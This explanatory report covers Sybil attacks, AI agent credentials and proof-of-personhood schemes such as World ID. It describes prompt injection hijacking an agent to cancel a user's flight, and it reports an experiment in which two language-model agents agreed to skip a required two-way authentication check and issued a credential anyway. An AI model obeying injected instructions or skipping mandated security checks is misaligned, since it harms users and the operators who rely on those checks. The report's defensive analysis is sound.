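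Agents also handle small sums. On Base, the median agent in the researchers' payment data had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of a rating, but it would hardly tempt a serious criminal unless he could repeat the fraud many times. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether false ratings had caused financial losses. The designers of ERC-8004 expected other services to filter the ratings before anyone relied on them. A few services had begun to do so, but the independent system for judging reviewers that the designers anticipated did not yet exist.

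### Manufacturing a trusted counterparty

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how one agent could register many identities that pose as its satisfied customers, vouch for one another and build up clean histories. Another agent looking for a supplier checks these records and sees what looks like a popular business with many independent endorsements. Any genuine warning gets lost among the false praise.

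Suppose Maria Novak's agent needs to hire a translation service. The man behind Daniel Marsh registers one translation agent and 40 customers, and has each customer rate the agent 100. At the median price on Base, the ratings cost him about 11 cents, plus the cost of setting up the accounts. Then a real customer pays for a translation, receives nothing, and rates the agent 0. The agent's average rating is still 4,000/41, or nearly 98.

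The median rating here is 100 because 40 of the 41 customers are invented. Using the median instead of the average would protect only against a few extreme ratings. If Novak's agent counted only ratings with proof of payment, the man could have his invented customers buy translations from his own agent. These payments would be real, like the repayments in Marsh's credit file, but they would cost him only the transaction fees because the money moves between his own accounts.

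Reid and colleagues suggest linking every agent to a verified principal, the party it acts for. Novak's agent could then see that the 40 customers and the translation service belong to the same man. If it discarded his ratings of his own service, only the real customer's rating of 0 would remain. Without that link, a cryptographic credential can show that each customer's rating is authentic but not that the customers are independent.

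If other victims complain, the man can abandon the translation agent and register a new one. Friedman and Resnick's cheat also starts again under a new identity, but this man can invent the good reputation a newcomer would otherwise have to earn. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they combine reports about others, so a reputation system also has to encourage negative reports. As of August 2026, they knew of no system in use that did this or resisted Sybil attacks.

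### Deposits, fees and probation

A registration fee limits identities by budget, much as Douceur's puzzle limits them by computing power. If an identity costs $10, a party with $10,000 can buy 1,000. To deter a fraud that brings in $50 per identity, the fee would have to exceed $50, and every honest user would pay it too.

A refundable deposit costs honest users less than a nonrefundable fee. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put up a stake and lose it if someone successfully disputes their feedback, and a registry could ask sellers for a deposit on similar terms. If a fraudulent seller has only a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $100 to deter a $50 fraud. Someone also has to judge disputes fairly, or a dishonest competitor could use invented customers to make an honest seller lose its deposit.

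Probation makes newcomers wait and forgo some business. For example, a marketplace might let a new agent accept only small jobs for its first 30 days. Reid and colleagues similarly advise organisations to limit how much their agents risk with strangers. Such limits cap the damage from each new identity, but an operator can put 1,000 agents through probation at once and still wait only 30 days. If the marketplace instead requires a number of completed jobs, the operator can have the agents hire one another.

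All these measures also keep out some honest people. Friedman and Resnick note that an entry fee excludes those who would gain little from taking part. In the payment data from Base, a one-dollar fee would have exceeded what more than half of the agents had received. A deposit is hard on people with little spare cash, even if they get it back. Probation favours established agents, whose reputations can keep winning them customers even if a newcomer would do better work.

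A registry could reduce these costs by charging according to what an identity allows its holder to do. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the cost of influencing a score should rise with the value that depends on it, and the same principle could apply to registration. A student could then try out an agent for free, and would owe a deposit only when strangers began to trust it with their money.

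## What an AI agent's credential proves

When Maria Novak applied for benefits, the agency could compare her face with the photo on her driving licence. Suppose she now runs an AI agent that books travel under its own name, Novak Travel Helper. When the agent first visits an airline's website, the airline has no photo or birth record to compare it with. Almost everything the airline can learn about the agent comes from whoever built or runs it.

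An agent is also easy to copy exactly. If a technician copies its model, instructions and secret key to a second computer, both copies can log in, and a website can't tell which came first. *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), distinguishes four things that a record of an agent may identify.

| What the record identifies | Example of a record | Can running copies share it? |
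|---|---|---|
| The trained model | A digest of the numbers it learned in training | Yes |
| The configured agent | A digest of its standing instructions | Yes |
| One running program | A short-lived certificate | Normally not |
| Authority from a person or company | A token that lists what the agent may do | Yes, if someone copies the token |

An agent credential is a key, token or signed statement that an agent presents to identify itself or show its authority. What it proves depends on what it identifies and who issued it.

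### A signed web request, step by step

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name they give, which anyone can type, or by their internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

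Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant from the website assistant.example:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its website.
2. When the assistant requests a page from a shop, it adds a signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the web address of its keys. The list also includes the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
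3. The shop fetches the company's public keys from that address, picks the one with the right identifier, and checks the signature.
4. The shop stores the key for a while, so it can check later requests without fetching it again.

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone with a key published by assistant.example signed the request. That answers the same-party question, which is the protocol's main purpose. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The address may lead the shop to a company that can answer for the agent, but a fraudster can also register a website. He can run a hundred such addresses, or abandon one with a bad reputation and open another.

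The signature may also cover only part of the request. It must cover the shop's domain name, but it can leave out the particular page and the body of the request, which might contain an order. Someone who intercepted a minimal signature could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Castle's *how to authenticate openai operator requests using http message signatures* shows a request from OpenAI's agent with a signature that lasted one hour.

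A shop can also undermine the scheme by storing keys carelessly. Suppose an attacker gives his own address on a first visit, and the shop stores his public key. He then signs a second request with the same key but gives chatgpt.com as his address. If the shop looks up keys by identifier alone, it will find his key, confirm the signature and record a visit from ChatGPT. OpenAI could not stop this by changing its keys, because the shop never fetched them. Meunier and Major therefore require the shop to look up the address and key together.

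### What websites gain

A known agent has an original to check against, which is the key its operator has published. Before signatures, a program could claim to be ChatGPT by putting that name in its requests. With Web Bot Auth, an impostor also needs OpenAI's private key, unless the shop fails to check signatures properly. This makes impersonation harder even if the shop knows nothing about the people behind the agent.

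The shop can then put chatgpt.com on a list of permitted agents, limit how many requests it accepts from that address, and log which address signed each request. If an agent misbehaves, the shop can use the log to see where to complain, much as Jia Tan's signatures helped Collin identify the bad releases of XZ Utils. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agents' requests, that Amazon's agent-hosting service does so by default, and that the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures.

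Revocation is slower than blocking. If a thief steals the assistant's private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its website, but shops may keep using their stored copies. A shop that keeps copies for 24 hours and saved one just before the removal would accept the thief's signatures for almost another day. The draft has no channel for warning shops sooner.

Blocking an address can also shut out people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI's agent signs its requests as chatgpt.com, whoever is using it. If Maria Novak and the man behind Daniel Marsh both send it to the same shop, their requests carry the same verified address. If he abuses the shop, the shop can block everyone's ChatGPT agent or look for other evidence, such as which customer account he used. A separate key for each user would solve this problem, but Meunier and Major advise against it because it would let websites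 track individuals.

Someone still has to decide which addresses to trust. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, keeps a directory of "signed agents". According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, these are generally agents directed by end users, on platforms that sign their requests and follow Cloudflare's policy. In its instructions, Cloudflare asks operators to register the address of their keys with it.

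The blog Agent Community objects that this makes Cloudflare the arbiter of which agents can use the web. The objection is stronger against the directory than against the protocol, since any website can fetch keys and make its own list. But a small shop probably won't, so in practice Cloudflare may decide which agents the shop admits.

Operators can also describe their own agents. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard format for these descriptions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a similar card in Google's Agent2Agent protocol is weak because operators write it themselves and no outsider confirms its contents.

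### A token that names the agent and its principal

An airline that receives a request to cancel Novak's flight needs to know whether she allowed it. Many websites handle such permissions with OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service without receiving the password. For example, people use it to let a calendar app read their email.

In the simplest arrangement, Novak logs in to the airline and approves her agent's access, and the airline issues a token that the agent presents with its requests. If the token names only Novak, the airline's records won't show whether she or the agent acted.

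Otsuka and colleagues describe a better method, called an on-behalf-of flow. The agent sends Novak's token and its own credential to the airline's authorisation server, which issues a new token. Separate fields in this token identify Novak as the person represented and the agent as the actor. The booking system checks both identities and the permissions, and can log who did what for whom. If the agent needs further approval while Novak is away from her computer, a related method sends a request to her phone.

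Of the credentials discussed here, this kind of token comes closest to answering the accountability question, because it names the principal. It also lets the airline recognise the same customer account and agent later. But it doesn't show that the customer exists or has only one account. Assurance of either depends on the identity proofing behind the account. If Daniel Marsh has an account with the airline, the token will correctly name him as the principal, and his inventor can approve requests on his phone.

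An ordinary token also works for anyone who copies it, as Moltbook's API keys did. Newer versions require the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

Even a genuine token used by the right agent doesn't prove that Novak wanted a particular action. Suppose her agent reads a hotel review containing hidden instructions to cancel her flight, and obeys them. This attack is called prompt injection. The agent's credential is still valid, and the airline's log shows that Novak's agent cancelled the flight on her behalf. She gave the agent permission to manage bookings, but she never asked for the cancellation.

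A further problem arises when agents delegate tasks to other agents. Novak might let her agent spend 800 dollars on a trip. Her agent then lets a hotel agent spend 300 dollars of that, and the hotel agent asks a payment agent to pay. Each step should narrow the permissions, so the payment agent should never be able to spend the full 800. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single step well, but no deployed protocol can prove at the third or fourth step which person authorised the action.

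Services also describe permissions differently. If one uses "manage trip" and another uses "book room", a computer can't determine whether the second is narrower unless someone has defined how the two permissions relate.

### Checking programs inside a company

A company can identify its own agents more easily, because it installed them and controls the computers they run on. Many companies identify programs with SPIFFE, a standard for giving running software its own credentials. SPIRE, the main software that implements SPIFFE, can issue these credentials without a password.

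Suppose a bank runs an agent that reads fraud reports and needs access to a customer database. An administrator registers a name for the agent and the properties a program must have to use that name, such as the system account it runs under, a digest of its software package, and details of the machine. When the agent asks for a credential, SPIRE inspects the running program and, if its properties match, issues a short-lived certificate. The agent and the database then show each other their certificates and open an encrypted connection. Another program on the same machine can't get the agent's certificate just by asking for it.

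The certificate shows that the connecting program has the registered properties, which answers the same-party question for software. The bank can answer the other questions from its own records, since it knows that it installed the agent, how many copies it started and which employee is in charge. An outsider who sees only the certificate has to trust the bank's records.

SPIRE also checks the program's surroundings and software, not what the model will do next. An agent controlled by a prompt injection can pass every check because its software package is unchanged.

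Many companies don't yet manage agents this carefully. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, so their logs may not show which agent used a key. Organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents.

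### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's identity guidelines mostly leave out software agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST proposed a project to test existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, on AI agents, and asked for comments. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds example systems with commercial products, would run the project.

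The concept paper covers agents inside businesses and government agencies. Possible test cases are agents that help office staff, analyse security data, or write and install software. The project would try to link each agent to a particular user, so that the user's organisation can control what it delegates. It would also try to link each logged action to the agent that took it. The paper also lists basic questions that had no agreed answer, such as whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware.

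Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of this first effort, though they said later work could cover public-facing or individual agents. It makes sense to start where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. But a shop would learn little from a successful demonstration about how to treat a stranger's agent.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) announced a talk at a conference on 10 November 2026 about what NIST had learned from the responses and how they had shaped the planned project. The next step is to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents, authenticate them and control what they may do. Booth and colleagues had said that the final product would be a practical guide, with an example system and the lessons from building it.

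### Hundreds of copies under one credential

Otsuka and colleagues warn that an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once under a single identity, each with the same valid credential. Many operators do this for ordinary reasons. A bank might start 300 copies of its fraud-report agent on a busy morning and stop most of them by lunch. As on Moltbook, the copies become a problem when someone else counts them as separate parties.

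A marketplace that lets agents vote on sellers could count credentials instead of connections, so that 300 copies of an agent sharing one credential get one vote. This works until their operator obtains 300 credentials, each with its own key. A limit on requests per credential has the same weakness.

Sharing a credential also makes it harder to find out what happened. If a malicious web page hijacks one of the 300 copies, the log may show only the credential they all use. The bank can revoke that credential, which also stops the 299 healthy copies, or leave the hijacked one running while it investigates. Giving each copy its own certificate avoids this choice, provided the bank also records which copy received which certificate.

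Special hardware can make copying more expensive. Some processors have a protected area that can prove to an outsider which code it is running. An operator can tie a credential to one such area, so a copied credential won't work on another machine. But the operator can buy or rent more machines and get a credential for each. The hardware therefore helps to tell running copies apart, but it doesn't show how many parties control them.

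### Swarms of individually valid agents

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) explicitly addresses this threat, in which an attacker runs a swarm of distinct agents, each with a valid identity. Its proposed framework combines four kinds of evidence about an agent: a digest of its model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and signed statements that link it to a human owner and limit what it may do.

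Ramil and colleagues prove a theorem they call "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance". It shows that an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent, assuming he can't forge signatures and no two agents share an identifier. The theorem doesn't limit how many agents he can register himself, because each of them has its own key. They acknowledge this in a remark and rely on fees to prevent mass registration, but an attacker with enough money can pay them.

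The other evidence doesn't reliably expose a swarm either. A thousand agents with the same model digest could be one operator's swarm, or they could belong to different honest owners who chose the same model.

The behaviour record is meant to reveal when somebody has secretly replaced an agent's model. In the researchers' example, an agent normally takes about 200 milliseconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the time differs from normal by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds would trigger it. If each agent in a swarm behaves consistently from the start, there is no change to detect, just as Daniel Marsh's careful repayments gave his bank no reason for alarm.

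The link to a human owner looks more promising. An owner signs a statement accepting the agent, so he can't easily deny later that he accepted it. But the framework lets people use existing identifiers, including email addresses and identifiers they create themselves. The man behind Marsh could invent a thousand owners with one agent each. To rule this out, someone outside the framework would have to check the owners.

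### When agents run the check themselves

A protocol can also fail because of the software that carries it out. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, put language models in charge of the entire exchange. Each agent had a long-lasting identifier, with its public key on a shared ledger, and statements about the agent signed by other parties. Ordinary software tools created and checked the signatures, but the models decided when to use the tools and what to send.

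The researchers set up two organisations with two agents each. Inside each organisation, a new agent and an issuing agent had to prove their identities to each other before the issuer gave the new agent a fuller credential. The new agent could then use that credential to authenticate to an agent in the other organisation. The researchers ran the exchange inside each organisation 100 times with each model, and the one between organisations 10 times. The models included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

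In one run, an agent failed to authenticate. The two agents' instructions required checks in both directions, but they agreed that a check in one direction was enough, and the issuer gave out the credential. This happened because the agents chose to skip a check, not because the signatures failed.

This was the only security-critical incident in all the runs, so it doesn't show that agents often skip authentication. The models were also much weaker than those available in December 2026. But an attacker can keep trying, and may also try to persuade the issuer, which nobody did in this experiment.

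Most failures were harmless but inconvenient. Agents lost track of data they had already received, waited indefinitely for more, or misspelled part of a credential, which invalidated its signature. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code with fixed rules pass the credentials instead. The model would still start conversations, interpret claims, and decide whether privacy rules allow it to share a credential. An issuer's code could then block the process until both checks had succeeded, regardless of what the two models agreed.

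### Who vets a shopping agent, and who bears the loss

When an agent spends money, a shop also wants to know who will pay if something goes wrong. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. Visa vets agents and keeps a directory of approved agents' public keys. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the signature indicates whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognise the customer.

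The shop therefore relies on Visa's vetting instead of an operator's description of its own agent, which makes it harder to pass off a malicious program as an approved shopping agent. But Visa vets only the agent, and the bank or other card issuer has to check the customer. If Daniel Marsh has a real credit card, his inventor can use an approved agent to shop with it. Visa has correctly approved the agent, the bank has correctly recognised its customer, and the card works. If nobody pays the bill, the lender loses the money, as in any other bust-out.

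An agent's signature can help prove which agent placed an order, but not who should pay if the order is wrong. Suppose Novak asks for a flight to Portland, Oregon, and her agent buys one to Portland, Maine. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to 50 dollars, but that limit may not apply because Novak authorised the agent to buy a ticket. Whether she, the agent's developer, the airline or the card issuer should pay depends on the law, their contracts and the card network's rules for disputes.

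Ramil and colleagues suggest that an agent's owner lock up collateral in advance to compensate potential victims. If the owner locks up 1,000 dollars and the agent causes a loss of 50,000, the victim can count on only 1,000. The researchers accept that their system can prove which registered owner is liable but can't make him pay the rest, and a court may struggle to find an owner who used a pseudonym.

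They also propose a waiting period for large transactions. In their example, a trade above 10,000 dollars waits about 13 minutes, so an owner who notices a problem can withdraw permission before the trade goes through. This protects an honest owner from a faulty agent but doesn't stop an owner who wants the fraud to succeed.

### Agents that look like ordinary browsers

All these schemes depend on the agent presenting its credential. An operator can instead have the agent use a website as a person would, through an ordinary browser and the user's own account.

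A legal dispute over this began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can buy things for its user. Amazon objected that the assistant shopped on its site without identifying itself as an agent. A court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, that barred the assistant from making purchases on Amazon.

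On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the assistant had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

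Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling did not end the lawsuit, which was still continuing in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

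Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports the court's view that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. He concludes that no statute lets retailers bar such traffic. That conclusion seems too broad, because the ruling was on a preliminary injunction and concerned how likely Amazon was to win on particular claims. Even so, the ruling makes it harder for a website to treat an agent as an intruder just because it didn't identify itself.

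The court's view also affects who is responsible for a purchase. If Novak is the user, Amazon can turn to her as the account holder, whether she clicked the button herself or had the assistant do it. An OAuth token naming both Novak and the assistant would give Amazon a clearer record, though Novak would still be the user. But if the account is in Daniel Marsh's name, Amazon cannot use the ruling or the token to find out who is behind Marsh.

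Amazon could ask agents to sign their requests, but Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is automated or human, or whether it is trying to hide. Ordinary browsers don't sign requests with Web Bot Auth, so a shop that refused all unsigned visitors would turn away most of its human customers. An agent may also have a harmless reason to present itself as a common browser, since some websites won't display properly otherwise.

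This gives a dishonest operator a simple way around a block. If a shop has banned his agent's address, he can send the agent back without its signature, and it will look like an ordinary visitor. This makes him a concealer, trying to avoid a match with his own record, and he doesn't need to forge anything. To keep him out without turning away people like Novak, the shop needs evidence about the person behind the browser, which an agent's credential wasn't designed to supply.

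## Limiting each person to one credential, and tying agents to people

Some of that evidence could come from proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a human, and usually that the human has only one account, without revealing who the human is. Douceur's result suggests that large systems need a trusted authority to stop one party from taking on many identities. Many personhood schemes set up such an authority and then try to keep it from learning what people do with their accounts.

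### One credential per person from each issuer

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential certifying that its holder is a real person. The paper requires an issuer to give each person at most one credential, and either to let it expire soon or to check from time to time that the original holder still has it. It also requires that nobody, including the issuer, be able to use the credential to connect the holder's visits to different websites.

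When a US regulator asked for public comments on internet rules in 2017, bots generated nearly 18 million of them. If each credential had allowed only one comment, whoever ran those bots would have needed the credentials of millions of people.

Many kinds of organisation could issue credentials. A tax office could offer one to everyone with a tax number, and British Columbia's government was already issuing something similar in 2024. Other issuers could rely on biometrics, or on people vouching for one another. Adler and colleagues assume that AI can't pass as a human offline and can't break the best cryptography. Enrolment therefore has to depend on a physical event, such as a visit to a passport office, and the credential is only as reliable as the evidence from that event. For example, a man with two genuine passports in different names might get two credentials.

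Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, which lets people avoid an issuer they distrust. If a website accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open up to five accounts, too few for a large swarm. The website can choose a different limit, such as three accounts per credential.

The man who invented Daniel Marsh could get a credential without any mistake by the issuer, because he is a real human and it would be his first. He could then use it to open an account as Daniel Marsh on any website that doesn't check names. The credential would limit how many accounts he can hold there and show that a human opened this one, but it wouldn't show that Marsh exists.

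### Proving membership without giving a name

In one design for such a credential, Maria Novak's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list. When she joins a forum, her phone scrambles the secret together with the forum's web address to make a tag. The phone sends the tag with a proof that the tag came from one of the secrets behind the list.

| What Novak does | Tag the website receives | What the website can tell |
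|---|---|---|
| Joins a forum | 4F7 | A person on the list, new to this forum |
| Tries to join the same forum again | 4F7 | This person already has an account |
| Joins a shop | B92 | A person on the list, new to this shop |

Real tags are much longer. The forum and the shop can't tell that 4F7 and B92 belong to the same person, even if they pool their records with the issuer.

The phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic illustration, Novak has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Novak then says whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so after 20 correct answers the friend is convinced that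 the balls differ, though he never learns which is red. In the same way, the phone's proof shows the forum that Novak's secret corresponds to one of the entries on the list without revealing which one.

This hides only the link through the credential. If Novak gives both websites the same email address, or uses a browser with unusual settings, they can still connect her accounts.

### World ID

The largest scheme of this kind is World ID, from the project World (formerly Worldcoin). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company that developed it. Adler and Hitzig also worked at OpenAI, though their paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other scheme.

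To get a full World ID, a person visits an Orb, a device that scans the face and irises. According to TokenPost, the system deletes the images immediately after processing them and spreads anonymised fragments of data across a network of computers, which confirm that each person registers only once. World says an upgrade in April 2026 added account recovery, key replacement and single-use tags.

World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined, but Orbs had verified only slightly more than 18 million of them, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project. Only the verified people have passed the iris check for duplicates. World originally aimed to verify a billion people and had reached less than 2% of that by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує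 працівників* (2026).

A website may accept World ID without requiring the iris check, because each company chooses its level of verification, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In October 2026, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries. The app handles three types of proof, but Proof of Human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

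Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reports that World attracted people by offering cryptocurrency for an iris scan and has drawn scrutiny from regulators on three continents. Kenya suspended World's sign-ups in August 2023. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 after complaints, including that World had scanned minors. Some governments have since lifted their restrictions.

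### Why finding a duplicate is harder than matching a face

World also offers a check for Zoom video calls that compares the face on screen with a new selfie and with the picture an Orb took at enrolment. TokenPost's account of deleted images suggests that the user's own device keeps this picture. These comparisons are one-to-one, whereas enrolment needs a one-to-many search that compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled.

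Every extra comparison is another chance of a false match. The average number of false matches per newcomer is the number of people enrolled multiplied by the false-match rate.

| People to compare with | False-match rate | Average false matches per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a login) | 1 in a million | 0.000001 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
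| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |

A false-match rate of one in a million is excellent for unlocking a phone. But with 10 million people enrolled, an honest newcomer would falsely match about ten of them on average, so almost every newcomer would look like a duplicate. A rate of one in a billion would reduce that average to 0.01, but the system would still wrongly flag about 10,000 of the next million newcomers. If World reached its goal of a billion people, it would need a rate 100 times lower again to do as well.

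Checking more than one body part makes false matches much rarer. If each eye has a false-match rate of one in a million and the errors are independent, both eyes of two strangers will match only once in a trillion comparisons. The errors aren't quite independent, since the same camera takes both pictures. Requiring both eyes to match also makes it easier to enrol twice. If the system fails to recognise a returning eye 1% of the time, a person seeking a second credential has about a 2% chance of escaping detection.

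That person is a concealer, and a patterned contact lens may improve his chances.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) makes the same calculation for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which has enrolled more than a billion people. At a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, a newcomer's iris would falsely match those of about 10,000 people already enrolled. Aadhaar therefore records ten fingerprints and two irises, and treats someone as a possible duplicate only if several of them match the same record.

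Ford points out that a cheat could exploit this by enrolling a second identity with mostly artificial fingerprints and irises but one real thumbprint. A single matching thumb would not trigger the duplicate alarm, and he could use it for later logins that check only one finger. If anyone became suspicious, he could say that in a database of a billion people many strangers must match his thumb. To enrol the artificial prints, he would have to fool the scanner or bribe its operator.

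### Everyone in one place at one time

Ford prefers pseudonym parties, a method he and Jacob Strauss proposed in 2008 that does not involve comparing people with one another. People gather in an enclosed space before a deadline, when the organisers close the entrances. People then leave one at a time, each showing a code on a phone for an organiser to scan, and nobody may go back in. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who was there can compare the number of codes with the number of people. Each code is a token that works until the next party, perhaps a month or a year later.

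Attendees don't have to show a document or give a name, and they may even wear masks. Each person can get only one token because nobody can be in two places at once. If many towns hold parties, they therefore all need the same deadline, even though noon in one place is three in the morning in another. Ford suggests varying the time from one event to the next.

He objects for the same reason to schemes that let people choose when to be checked. If groups confirm over video that each new member is human, a woman can appear before one group on Monday and another on Tuesday under a different name. Both groups have met a human, but neither can tell that it was the same one. Repeating the check every year doesn't help, since she can renew both identities on different days. World can let people enrol whenever they like only because it compares their irises with everyone else's. A scheme without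 such a search has to test everyone at the same time, which is also one of Douceur's conditions.

Some projects hold simultaneous checks in small groups, but Ford shows that hired helpers can defeat these too. If members can stay verified by attending only half of their meetings, an attacker with 100 invented members needs only about 50 helpers for each round. When two invented members are placed in the same pair, they can vouch for each other without anyone attending. A pseudonym party requires a person to be physically present for each token, every time.

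These events would be inconvenient, and nurses on duty, prisoners and people who can't travel would miss the deadline. Ford proposes that people at work agree to location tracking during the event, to prove that they weren't collecting a token elsewhere. Organising such events across a country would also take an enormous amount of work. World has 18 million verified users, which is evidence that people will accept a scan at a time that suits them.

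### From a person to her agents

A verified person can also vouch for an AI agent. In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets people with a verified World ID delegate it to AI agents. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, the user connects her proof through a web interface, generates an API key and links it to an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The agent can then prove to participating websites that a unique human is behind it.

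According to MEXC, one person can link several agents, and websites can recognise that they belong to the same person. A marketplace that required a personhood credential could have exposed the translation agent whose 40 satisfied customers were all agents belonging to the man behind Daniel Marsh. All 41 agents would show the same tag, so the marketplace could discard the 40 ratings without knowing who he was. A single root credential for each human would be one way to provide the link to a verified principal that Reid and colleagues suggested.

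A fee can't achieve this because it doesn't show how many people are behind the agents, as a research engineer at the World Foundation argued in MEXC's report.

However, the tag works only within one website. A person's tag is different on each site, which keeps a forum and a shop from tracking Novak but also hides a swarm that puts one agent on each of 1,000 websites. An operator banned from one marketplace can also start again at the next.

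Other tools record a person's approval of particular actions. The software company Vercel lets developers make an agent wait for a verified human's approval, and it records each approval. This is better evidence of consent than a general permission, though a person who approves 50 requests a day may not read them all. Okta plans a product called Human Principal, which would let a service limit requests per human instead of per agent. In April, World described this as a plan, not a commitment.

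The link from person to agent has the same weak points as other agent credentials. A thief who copies Novak's API key might pass his own agent off as hers. A prompt injection could hijack her agent, and the agent would still be able to prove that a unique human is behind it.

### Renting, selling and coercion

The man behind Marsh can get only one credential himself, but he can rent other people's. Suppose 40 people each rent him a credential for 10 dollars. His 40 invented customers can then show 40 different tags. No improvement in iris scanning would catch this, because each tag belongs to a different real person.

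The rule still raises his cost for 40 ratings from about 11 cents, on a registry without personhood checks, to 400 dollars. That makes a fraud that brings in 50 dollars unprofitable, but not one that brings in 5,000. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on the rental price. Adler and colleagues note that people already help bots by solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block them, for a fraction of a cent each. A credential should cost more, because one worker can solve thousands of puzzles a day but can supply only one account at a website that allows one per person.

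If a website catches the fraud and bans the tag, the person who rented it out can't use that website again. This may deter someone who depends on the marketplace for work, but it will hardly worry someone who had never heard of it. Reid and colleagues exclude failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so their framework doesn't settle how to deal with such people.

A sensible buyer would pay less for a credential sold outright if the seller could report it lost, recover it and sell it again. But if an issuer replaces lost credentials too readily and is slow to cancel the old ones, one person can end up with several that work. Short expiry periods and fresh face checks limit the damage from theft, but they do less against rentals, because the real holder can be paid another 10 dollars to take a new selfie.

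Some holders are forced to let others use their credentials. An abusive husband can take his wife's phone and make her look into the camera, and a credential kept on a phone gives her no moment of privacy from him. For voting, Ford suggests a remedy that does, borrowed from research on electronic elections. At the party, each person enters a private booth where a machine prints one real token and several fake ones. Only she knows which is real, so she can hand a fake to her husband, or to someone who has paid for her vote, and neither can tell the difference. If her husband will be watching her afterward, she can use the real token before leaving the booth to assign her vote to someone she trusts.

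### When the issuer invents people

An issuer can cheat on a larger scale than any of its users. It could add a million secrets of its own to the list, and each would produce valid tags. Websites would have trouble noticing because they can't see which entry a visitor's tag came from. This resembles the New Jersey fraud, in which sham companies reported false payment histories to the credit bureaus, except that here the organisation keeping the records would be inventing the people.

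A dishonest employee or a hacked scanner could do the same on a smaller scale. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and publishing parts of the software. An auditor can check that the software rejects duplicates, but it is harder to confirm that 18 million entries came from 18 million visits to an Orb, especially if the issuer has deleted the pictures.

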